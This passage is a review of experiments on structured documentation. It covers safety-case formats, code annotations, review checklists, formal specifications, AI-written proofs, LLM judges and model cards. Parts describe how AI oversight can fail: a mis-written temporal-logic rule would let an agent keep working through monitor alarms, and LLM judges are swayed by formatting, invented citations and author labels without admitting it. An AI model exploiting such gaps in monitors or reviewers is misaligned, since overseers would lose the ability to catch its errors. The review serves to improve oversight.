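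Holloway had not tested the forms and thought a good test would be very difficult to design. The experimenter would have to decide whether it is worse for a format to leave readers unconvinced by a true claim or to convince them of a false one. The result could also depend on who the readers were and on whether the format was meant for writing, reading or updating arguments.

Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, developed two textual formats in more detail, one like an essay and the other a table. They drew on research into how people learn from texts, but explicitly did not discuss which format was better. They advise writers to state each assumption only once, because repetition may give an assessor more confidence than the system deserves. The risk tables that did well in Labunets and colleagues' experiments repeat entries across many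 rows. Repetition could therefore help readers find facts but also make them too trusting, and an experiment that scored only the facts they found would not detect the excess trust.

### From students to expert reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students, which may matter less than it seems for simple reading tasks. Professionals did better with tables than with icon diagrams, just as students did. Participants' experience or knowledge did not significantly change which format worked better in any of Labunets and colleagues' experiments. But the groups of professionals had only 20 or 21 members, and participants rated their own knowledge, so a moderate effect of expertise could have gone unnoticed.

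Short training is a greater concern, because it probably hurts diagrams more than tables. Almost every adult has read a table, while the students had ten minutes to learn about CORAS. Labunets and colleagues cite an experiment by Ottensooser and others in which all participants understood written descriptions of business processes well, but only students who already knew the diagram notation understood the diagrams well. An engineer who has read GSN for ten years might lose little or nothing by using it. But safety cases, like security risk assessments, have a few expert authors and many other readers, and a company director or customer who opens one for the first time is more like the students.

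A real safety case may also be larger than the risk models in these experiments, each of which fitted into one table or diagram that participants could search on a screen. It may refer to many documents and take weeks to review. Reviewers would then spend more of their time navigating, which could favour design slices or collapsible diagrams, but these experiments did not test that.

The results are least informative about how well readers can judge whether evidence is sufficient. Students could answer the questions about requirements and risks from the document alone. To judge sufficiency, an expert reviewer also needs outside knowledge, and experts often disagree about how much evidence is enough. A format that raised recall from 0.68 to 0.88 would give the reviewer more of the relevant facts, but the reviewer might still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

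The better format might depend on how well the reader knows the subject. Heavner and Holloway cite research in which readers new to a subject learned more from fully explicit text, while readers who knew it well learned more from text with gaps they had to fill in. They therefore suggest the essay format for assessors new to a system and the terser table for those who already know it.

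## Experiments with annotated code and code review checklists

A machine can check some of the annotations in code, but the accuracy of others depends on whoever last updated them. Researchers have measured how both kinds affect programmers, and what happens when an annotation is wrong. They have also planted flaws in code and counted how many reviewers found them, with and without a checklist.

### Checked and unchecked annotations

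Here is a working version, in the programming language Python, of the function that calculates a refusal rate:

```
def refusal_rate(refused: int, total: int) -> float:
    """Returns: refusals as a percentage of all requests."""
    return 100 * refused / total
```

The type names in the first line mean that the function takes two whole numbers (`int`) and returns a number that may have decimals (`float`). The text in triple quotes is a docstring, a description for human readers, and its "Returns" tag describes the result.

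Suppose that in a later test some requests time out before the model can reply. A programmer decides to leave these out of the calculation but forgets to update the docstring:

```
def refusal_rate(refused: int, total: int, timed_out: int) -> float:
    """Returns: refusals as a percentage of all requests."""
    return 100 * refused / (total - timed_out)
```

The tag is now false because the function no longer divides by all requests. If 500 requests produce 480 refusals, 16 timeouts and 4 harmful replies, the old function returns 96.0% and the new one 99.2%. Someone who trusts the tag will write in the model card that the model refused 99.2% of all requests, and no program will warn them.

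A static type checker, which compares type names with the code before the program runs, would flag any older code that still calls the function with two numbers instead of three. But it would accept the new calculation, since the result is still a decimal number. It would also accept a call that swapped `refused` and `total`, since both are whole numbers.

A proved contract can catch more. The programmer specifies what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards, and a verification tool tries to prove that the code complies for every permitted input. Written as a contract, the "Returns" tag would be "result × total = 100 × refused". The old code satisfies this, apart from rounding, but the new code does not, because 99.2 × 500 is 49,600 and 100 × 480 is 48,000. The proof would fail, and the programmer would have to correct either the code or the contract.

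Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues (2014) consider static types easier to maintain than written documentation because the compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, enforces them. It does not enforce comments or docstring tags. Python ignores type names when it runs a program, so a type name such as `int` serves only as a comment unless the team uses a type checker.

Unchecked hints can also be hard for software to use. In the language Smalltalk, programmers often name a value after its expected type, as in "aString". Nierstrasz and co-workers report that, across 114 projects, a standard tool could extract a type from just over 36% of such names, and that better rules raised this to just over 50%. These figures don't measure how often the hints were correct.

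### Type names with and without a checker

Type names could help programmers by showing them what a piece of code expects and by letting a checker catch mistakes. Spiza and Hanenberg (2014), in *Type names without static type checking already improve the usability of APIs*, tested only the first benefit. Their 20 participants wrote programs using an unfamiliar API, a set of functions that one piece of software offers to others. Participants worked faster with type names than without them, even though nothing checked the names. However, a single wrong type name made them significantly slower than they were with no type names.

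With only 20 participants, the size of either effect would be uncertain, but their direction still matters for AI documentation, where tags such as "measured" and "assumed" are also unchecked. A programmer who trusts a wrong type name will usually discover the mistake when the program fails, but a reviewer may never learn that a claim tagged "measured" was a guess, so the harm could be greater than a delay.

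An older experiment by Prechelt and Tichy isolated the benefit of type checking. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 34 participants always had documentation and type names, but only one of the two versions of C they used checked the types of values passed to functions. Checking significantly reduced development time on one of the two tasks and made no significant difference on the other.

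Hanenberg and colleagues' experiment shows which mistakes a type checker helps programmers fix. Thirty-three people, most of them students, completed nine tasks in Java, which has static types, and nine equivalent tasks in Groovy, which the researchers used as Java without types. About half started with Java and the rest with Groovy. The table gives average times.

| Task | Java (static types) | Groovy (no types) |
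|---|---|---|
| Fix type error 1 | 3 min 56 s | 15 min 28 s |
| Fix type error 2 | 2 min 27 s | 14 min 9 s |
| Fix semantic error 1 | 18 min 31 s | 13 min 34 s |
| Fix semantic error 2 | 8 min 27 s | 7 min 9 s |
| Use unfamiliar classes (five tasks combined) | 60 min 47 s | 80 min 7 s |

A program has a type error when it uses the wrong kind of value somewhere. In one task, a video game command received a player and a level in the wrong order. The Java compiler caught this immediately, while the Groovy program failed only later, at some distance from the mistake. Participants fixed type errors roughly four to six times as fast in Java.

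A semantic error is a mistake in what a program does, even though all its types are correct. In one task, a missing instruction left a player on the old square of the board as well as the new one. The type checker could not detect this, just as a logic checker cannot detect an informal fallacy. Average times for semantic errors were shorter in Groovy, but this is poor evidence that types do harm. Each group was significantly faster in the language it used second, so practice probably mattered more than types.

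The Java programs had both type names and a checker, and the Groovy programs had neither, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Hanenberg and colleagues also renamed variables to remove hints about their types, which may have made the Groovy programs harder to understand than ordinary ones. Participants used a simple text editor, but Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) found that static types still made an unfamiliar API easier to use in Eclipse, a full programming environment. *Type Systems And Programmers* (Faldborg and Nielsen, 2015) compared typed and untyped APIs in Dart, where types are optional, with inconclusive results.

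All these experiments measured time. In Hanenberg and colleagues' study, participants worked on each task until the program passed its tests, so everyone who finished had a correct answer. A reviewer, by contrast, has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether a flaw remains.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In code review, programmers read a colleague's changes before the changes become part of a product. Many organisations give reviewers a checklist. Some of its effect may come from telling reviewers what kind of problem matters, which a single sentence could do. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated that effect from the effect of the checklist itself.

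Researchers asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users on a website and contained two planted security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group received no special instructions. A second learned that the review was about security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same security instructions and a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a tailored one with seven questions that were all relevant to the code. Both checklists had questions that could lead a reviewer to the planted flaws.

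| Condition | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instructions had a large effect, and the checklists added little or nothing. Eight of the 33 people without instructions (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the 117 who were told to focus on security (72%), so the probability tripled. Braz and colleagues write that the instructed participants were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds (people who found one divided by people who did not), which rose from 8/25 to 84/33.

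The tailored checklist had an unrealistic advantage, because the people who wrote it knew where the flaws were. Even so, it beat instructions alone by seven percentage points on MD5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment, with 41 people in each group, was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 28 points better.

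Participants' comments suggest why the checklists did not help more. A question about weak encryption helps only reviewers who know which methods are weak, and one reviewer with a checklist thought MD5, a weak method, was "a good choice". A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it helped, although ten said they could have found the flaws without it.

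Braz and colleagues report hit rates but no false-alarm rate. Reviewers who knew the task was about security might also have objected to more of the sound code. Better attention is another plausible explanation, since one person without instructions had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Similarly, in Boyd's experiment with datasheets, asking engineers about ethical problems worked at least as well as giving them a document.

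This suggests trying a simple instruction for reviewing safety claims before designing a 22-item form. A developer could tell a reviewer, "Look for places where the test conditions differ from the conditions in the claim." The form would be worth the extra work only if it helped reviewers more than that instruction did.

### Guiding reviewers through a checklist

If reviewers ignore checklists, software could make them follow one. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* with 67 developers from an outsourcing company in India. Most of the developers did not regularly review code. Each reviewed three changes to a text editor, and the changes contained 3, 9 and 10 defects.

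One group had no guidance, and a second had an 18-item checklist beside the code. The third had a guided checklist, which highlighted one piece of code at a time and showed only the questions that applied to it. Reviewers in the third group could not move on until they had marked each question as checked. The table gives the average share of defects found and the average total time.

| Review | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
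|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A, 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B, 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All reviews | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Total time | 51 min | 52 min | 82 min |

For each individual change, the median number of defects found was zero in every group, so at least half of each group found none. Detection rates this low make it hard to tell whether one method is worse than another. Many of the developers had already worked for more than eight hours that day.

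The guided checklist had its best result on the small change, but the gain was only from about 0.2 defects found per person to 0.6. It was statistically significant in one of the researchers' analyses but not in another. Reviewers with the guided checklist also spent an average of 25 minutes on this change, compared with 14 minutes for those without guidance, so they may have found more defects simply because they looked for longer. On the harder of the large changes, the ordinary checklist had a small advantage, which was clearer in defects found per minute than in the number found. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues report finding no strong relationship between guidance and performance.

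Other research is also mixed. According to Braz and colleagues, Oladele and Adedayo found that students using a checklist detected more defects and raised half as many false alarms. Braz and colleagues also cite three other studies that found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews but may make reviewers worse at simple ones. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' results do not support the claim about simple reviews, since both checklist groups had higher averages on the small change than the group without guidance.

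The survey also describes evidence that reviewers comment disproportionately on the files they see first. If the same is true of safety documents, the order of a template's fields could affect which flaws reviewers find, and a developer could benefit from putting the weakest evidence last.

### How people misread formal specifications

A formal specification describes what a system must do, in a language exact enough for software to check whether the system complies. People can still misunderstand these specifications. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for describing behaviour over time, G(x) means that x is true now and always will be, and F(x) means that x is true now or at some later time. An arrow means "if... then".

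Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to stop working permanently as soon as a monitor raises an alarm. These three formulas look similar:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(alarm → G(paused)) | Whenever there is an alarm, the agent is paused from then on. |
| F(alarm) → G(paused) | If there is ever an alarm, the agent is paused the whole time, even before the alarm. |
| alarm → G(paused) | If there is an alarm at the very start, the agent is paused the whole time. |

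Only G(alarm → G(paused)) expresses what the developer wants. The formula without an outer G or F is dangerous because it restricts the agent only if there is an alarm at the very start. If there isn't, a checker would approve an agent that kept working through any number of later alarms.

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied mistakes of this kind after attending a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed the error. The study tested 158 students in three rounds and 29 researchers in another. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. In the later rounds, they also judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

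People made errors in all three tasks, most often when translating English into LTL. The researchers made errors similar to the students', although 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that develops such logics. Training therefore does not fully protect people who write or review specifications from these errors.

The writer has to translate English into LTL, and mistakes in the translation are hard for a reviewer to catch. A mistranslated formula is still valid LTL, so the checker will apply it as written. The reviewer has to work out what the formula means and compare that with what the writer intended, which the document may not state. An English sentence beside each formula would help, but nothing checks that sentence, so it can become outdated like any other unchecked annotation.

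Explanations may make formal results less intimidating. *Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Wilson, 2023) presents research by Kaleeswaran and colleagues at Bosch, where engineers found formal notations and verification results hard to understand. Engineers who knew formal methods were more comfortable with an explanation of why a check had failed than with the software's raw output. But the study had no comparison group, and people can feel comfortable with a result they have misunderstood.

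*STL* (2023) offers a better design for testing reviewers of safety claims. Its 62 participants had to decide whether a formal specification guaranteed that one team would win a game of capture the flag. Every question had a right answer, and the researchers analyzed accuracy and confidence separately. An experimenter could replace the game with the paused agent and ask whether each of the three formulas guarantees that the agent stops.

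### What a proof leaves to the reviewer

Until recently, formal proofs were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use) in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover the compiled code that a chip runs, so they do not rely on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

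The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash, whereas a fuzz test can only try some of them. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

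The proofs are about 180 million lines long, but nobody needs to read them. Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because mistakes in a proof do no harm. A proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

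This would free reviewers from checking the reasoning, a great advantage over a safety case in prose. They would still have to check what "correct" means, since a valid proof can rest on a false premise or establish something other than the safety claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the proofs in this case. They cover 239 entry points, where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and inputs smaller than 64 MB. They apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of chip. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it should not touch).

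A reviewer can compare these limits with the claims that a developer might base on the proofs:

| Claim | Do the proofs support it? |
|---|---|
| A 10 MB file cannot crash the program through a tested entry point on the modelled system. | Yes |
| A 100 MB file cannot crash it. | No, because the limit is 64 MB. |
| The library cannot crash on an ordinary laptop. | No, because most laptops use other chips and run different compiled code. |
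| No function in the library can crash. | Only if the fuzz tests reach every function in every way that a program could use it. |
| The library gives correct results. | No, because a program can give a wrong answer and finish normally. |

The code flaws in Braz and colleagues' experiment show how much the last limit matters. A program that writes a password to a log file, or hashes it with MD5, may never crash or misuse memory. A proof like these would not expose either flaw or the outdated docstring, because `refusal_rate` can also return 99.2% instead of 96.0% without raising an error.

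A proof can show that code produces correct results if someone has specified what counts as correct. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressing data, follows the format's published standard. A reviewer who wants to know what this proof guarantees can read the standard. It is hard to see how anyone could write an equally exact standard for "usable help" with making a pathogen.

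## Language models as reviewers and writers of structured documents

Language models already review safety documents, as Claude did for Anthropic's 2026 risk report, and developers can also use them to write the documents. Structure may affect these reviewers differently from human ones. A person reading a large diagram can lose track of its branches, while a simple program can follow every link and list every goal with nothing beneath it. A language model can overlook a missing link because it reads the safety case as text and generates a likely review, rather than following each link as such a program would. It also learned from human writing, in which tidy layout, length and citations often accompany good work, so it may rate a document more highly for these features even when they add no evidence.

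### Reviewing safety cases in GSN

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four assurance cases written in GSN. The cases included a painkiller pump, the part of a self-driving car that predicts other vehicles' paths, and an instant messaging server. The models received each diagram as structured prose that kept the GSN labels. Where no such version existed, the researchers wrote one by hand.

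Each review applied one of the GSN standard's four review steps, from understanding the argument to attacking it. The researchers tried three prompts. The plain prompt explained GSN and the review step. A longer prompt also told the model to report each problem in a fixed notation, with a label, a description and a suggested remedy. The longest also included an example of a finished review. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

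The researchers had no list of the cases' true flaws, so they did not calculate hit rates. Instead, one of them graded every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. A coherent review was one with few invented or nonsensical statements. These are the average grades across all models and steps:

| Prompt | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
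| With fixed notation | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| With fixed notation and an example | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The fixed notation made the reviews far more informative but only slightly less likely to contain made-up information. A safety manager could easily mistake the detail in such a review for accuracy, just as a reviewer might with a well-formatted safety case.

Two goals in the pump's safety case had mistakenly been given the same label, G3. One was the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the risk of an overdose, and it had no support. The other made the same claim about an underdose and did have support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overdose claim had no evidence. Gemini reported in a single comment that both claims lacked evidence, which was right about the overdose claim but wrong about the underdose claim.

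All four models missed some duplicate labels and some undeveloped goals. Because these errors had known answers, Yu and colleagues could at least have reported a hit rate for them. An ordinary program would find every duplicate label in a fraction of a second, so it makes little sense to use a language model for that. The models also flagged cases for relying on outside documents that the models had not been given.

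The models also rated the cases, from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.8, but they did not agree on which cases deserved which ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to correct and filter the reviews, because the models invent problems, miss real ones and sometimes give advice too generic to use. They also warn that people may rely too much on the reviews. Much stronger models have since replaced all four and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study did not test whether GSN's structure helped the models, since none of them reviewed the same argument in ordinary prose.

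### Safety cases as graphs

Another approach is to train a model on the links themselves. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, treated each assurance case as a graph, in which each claim or piece of evidence is a text node and each supporting link connects two nodes. They used graph neural networks, which combine each node's text with information from its neighbours.

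One task was to predict whether two nodes should be linked. The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a real link higher than a pair of unconnected nodes. Guessing would score 0.5. On cases written by people, the two best networks scored 0.80 and 0.86, although the paper's abstract gives about 0.76. Small language models given only the text of the two nodes scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Removing the graph component from the best network lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.68, so the surrounding structure does help predict where links belong.

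This could help a reviewer find links an author forgot to draw. In the refusal example, a network might learn that a claim about test results usually links to a log. It would not learn whether a log of 500 replies is enough, because the training data show which links authors drew, not whether those links were justified. Ikhwantri and Marijan likewise say that their method finds patterns and does not assess soundness.

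The other task was to tell cases written by people from cases generated by GPT-4o. The best networks were right 97% of the time, but a program that always answered "machine" would have been right 85% of the time, because the test set had 61 machine-written cases and 11 human ones.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to authorship. Of the 46 human cases in the dataset, 39 were about drones and used a tree format other than GSN, while all 217 machine-written cases used GSN. A network could have done well by recognising the drone cases. The machine-written cases also lacked links until the researchers had GPT-4o add them with their own prompt, so the network may have detected the effects of that prompt. Even a perfect detector would only help a reviewer choose which cases to read more closely, because authorship doesn't determine whether an argument is sound.

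### Layout, length and citations

Researchers have studied bias in language-model judges for several years. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges favoured longer answers, eloquent but less accurate ones, and answers with attractive formatting or signs of authority. More recent measurements show that only some of these biases have faded.

Formatting can sway a language model's judgment even when two answers have the same content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of such answers, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. The models could call a tie, the correct verdict. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure. Three of the models also preferred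 padded answers to shorter ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. The order of the answers, a major concern in earlier research, made almost no difference.

Soumik's test shows how judges choose between equally good answers, but a reviewer of safety claims more often needs to know whether good formatting can make a judge prefer a worse answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this with pairs in which the wrong answer was better presented. On maths problems, three current models still chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when the wrong one had professional formatting. On general knowledge questions, invented citations misled judges much more often. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 79% of the time and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B only 51%, which is close to chance.

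The two tests used different questions, so they don't show that citations mislead judges more than layout does. A judge can redo a sum and ignore how it looks, but it can't check the answer to a general knowledge question this way if it doesn't know the answer. Most safety claims are closer to the general knowledge questions, because a reviewer who has only the document cannot rerun the developer's tests.

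Yin and colleagues did not measure the judges' scores on the same questions without the added cues, so some errors may reflect ignorance. But the citations must have caused many of them, because a warning about citations raised Gemma's score to 75% and Claude's to 91%. Asking the judges to check their own verdicts for bias helped less. In one case, Claude identified the cited research as fraudulent during this check but still reported no bias in its choice because the answer was relevant to the question. Warnings about formatting did not help at all, perhaps because formatting already caused few errors.

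A citation can also make a model too suspicious. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none (*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, 2026). With an invented citation, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate fell by about 7 percentage points on false claims but rose by 15 points on true ones. This resembles the reviewer in the earlier example, who caught more flaws only by objecting to more of everything. Some other models became more likely to accept false claims. The prestige of the cited journal had a negligible effect. The study tested only single claims, and a model reviewing a whole document might behave differently.

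Labels describing who wrote an answer also affect how language models judge it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown source's. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer who checked a machine reviewer by reading its reasons would miss this bias. A better check would be to submit the same safety claim twice, changing only a label such as "reviewed by experts", and compare the verdicts.

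### Model cards written by models

Language models can also fill in the fields. RiskRAG uses one to write the risk section of a model card, and newer tools write the whole card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests two such tools on 48 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template, and MCGenie writes a new card from the developer's files and research paper.

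MCTidy was instructed to add nothing, but one of the researchers compared its cards with the originals by hand and found invented or misread content in about 10% of the sections. "Ethical Considerations" and "Primary intended users" had errors most often, each in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, the tool copied the template's description of the ethics section into the section itself. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card. A completeness score would count these entries as complete.

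For MCGenie, Toma and colleagues used language models to score factual accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%) and between one and three faulty sections in each of the others. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size.

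These jurors had an advantage over the judges in Yin and colleagues' experiment, because they could read the cited files. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the cards, and it might overlook its own mistakes. The researchers did not confirm by hand that the flagged errors were real, and they did not look for errors the jury had missed. So 54% of the cards passed a machine review, but the share without errors could be higher or lower.

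Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *MetaGAI*, using 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Language models wrote the reference cards from all three sources. The models under test then wrote cards from the paper alone. Three other models graded a sample of 500 cards on five qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 5, including faithfulness (whether the sources support the text) and accuracy (whether technical details such as numbers and licences are correct).

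To check the grading, two doctoral students scored 100 cards, comparing reference cards with unedited drafts. The two students' scores had a correlation of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Two of the three machine judges correlated moderately or well with the students, but the third had almost no correlation with one student and a weak one with the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the three judges' scores, which reduces an unreliable judge's influence but does not remove it.

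Models that filled in more fields often didn't fill them in better. Gemma-3-27B filled 73% of the fields that the reference model cards had filled, with an average quality of 3.94, while GPT-5-Mini filled only 22% but scored 4.28. Agreement between models was also misleading. When three models drafted the reference cards independently, their drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of information, which led all three to write much the same placeholder text. They advise developers to treat generated cards as preliminary drafts for people to check.

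A reader may take a completed field as a sign that the developer thought about the topic, as one engineer did in Boyd's datasheet experiment. The strength of that sign depends on how much more often careful developers complete the field than careless ones do. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones complete a limitations field by hand. If the field is completed, there is then a 75% chance that the developer is careful. If every developer uses a model that always fills the field, the chance stays at 50%, however well the entry reads.

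Text written by hand can be careless or copied, and a generated entry that someone has checked against its source may be more accurate. But writing an entry by hand gives the developer a chance to notice that nobody ran a test. The developer can also draw on knowledge that is not in any file. Toma and colleagues told MCGenie to write "Insufficient information" when the files did not support an entry. It left the "Caveats" section empty in 12 of the 48 cards, while only three of the developers' own cards had no caveats.

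## Medical reports, journal checklists and privacy labels

Radiologists, journal reviewers and app developers use standardised fields, and researchers have tested these fields in ways that are rare for AI documentation. Researchers can compare a radiology report with the patient's later diagnosis, or an app's privacy label with the data the app sends. Journals can also give a checklist to the reviewers of randomly chosen papers and see whether those papers turn out better.

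### Radiology reports

Radiologists traditionally dictate their reports in free text. With structured reporting software, they choose standard phrases from menus instead. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009) explains that standard phrases make it easier for a computer to search thousands of reports. In free text, one radiologist may dictate "no bleeding" and another "no hematoma" for the same finding.

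The press release describes an experiment that Johnson, Chen and colleagues reported in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (2009). Thirty-four doctors training in radiology dictated reports on the same 25 brain scans of patients with suspected strokes. Four months later, they reported on the scans again, 16 by dictation and 18 with structured reporting software. A specialist graded all the reports against agreed interpretations of the scans and against diagnoses based on at least six months of follow-up.

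| Group | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round | Completeness, first round | Completeness, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation both times | 91.4 | 92.4 | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Dictation, then software | 91.5 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.3 |

All four changes were statistically significant. Compared with the change in the dictation group, the software lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and completeness by 18.3. The researchers expected the opposite, since fields should improve completeness most. The residents complained most often that the software took too long and restricted what they could report. If the menu has no phrase for a finding, a hurried doctor may leave the finding out.

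The residents watched a video of a senior doctor interpreting the scans, so they did not have to work out what the scans showed. The experiment therefore tested how well they recorded findings, which is close to the task of a developer filling in a model card. But it tested only one product, whose maker had since gone out of business, and Johnson and colleagues do not describe the groups as randomised.

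Newer templates have done much better. In *The influence of structured reporting*, a comparison of ultrasound reports on ten head and neck cases, structured reports averaged 72.4% for completeness and free-text reports 20.5%. The accuracy scores were 77.3% and 12.5%. The free-text accuracy score seems too low to reflect false statements alone, so it probably also penalised missing details. In *Impact of structured reporting on developing head and neck ultrasound skills*, 58 medical students wrote both kinds of report, and completeness was 97.7% with the template and 53.5% without it. Some of this gain may be automatic, because the template lists the items that graders look for.

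*Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality* has the most relevant result for reviewers. Two experienced supervisors judged residents' structured reports on scans of leg arteries to be more factually accurate than conventional ones. Supervisors also reviewed and edited the structured reports faster, while residents took about as long to write either kind. But the supervisors could presumably see which format they were reading, and a faster review is an improvement only if it catches as many errors.

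There is less evidence that structure helps readers understand a report. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, a University of Florida study found that free-text and structured reports conveyed the findings of a case with equal accuracy and efficiency. Still, readers may prefer structure. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, 16 of 18 radiologists found a structured report more useful than a free-text one, but they belonged to the panel that produced the template and compared only one pair of reports.

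Fixed menus cause the same problem in AI documentation. A developer who can record only "refused" or "complied" cannot report that a model refused twice and complied on the third attempt. Safety reviewers are experts, like the readers of radiology reports. But a developer has more to gain from hiding a problem than a radiologist, who has little to gain from hiding a stroke, because the developer wants to release its model. Many readers of a system card also have no access to the underlying tests, while a doctor who doubts a radiology report can look at the scan.

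### Checklists for journal reviewers

Researchers have more reason than radiologists to present their work favourably. Medical journals use checklists called reporting guidelines to try to make them disclose enough for readers to judge it. The best known, CONSORT, lists what a paper on a randomised trial should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Several trials have tested whether papers improve when reviewers use these lists.

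The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* ran two trials of checklists in peer review. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomly assigned papers to ordinary review or to review with a checklist, an added statistician, or both. Reviewers in the checklist groups received the checklist with a letter suggesting that they use it. In the later trial, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, had one senior statistician work through the relevant checklist and ask authors for whatever was missing. The statistician made an average of 13.5 suggestions per paper.

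Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a method that needs fewer resources. They emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report poorly and asked them to check each one. They ran one trial at seven journals on papers reporting results, and another at one journal on published plans for future trials.

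| Trial | Addition to ordinary review | Papers analysed | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | Checklist sent to reviewers | 115 | Quality of the report (36 to 180) | +0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | A statistician | 115 | Quality of the report (36 to 180) | +5.5 (4.3 to 6.7) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | A statistician using a checklist | 92 | Overall quality of the report (1 to 5) | +0.25 (−0.05 to 0.54) |
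| Speich and colleagues, results | Email about ten items | 243 | Share of the ten items adequately reported | +2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
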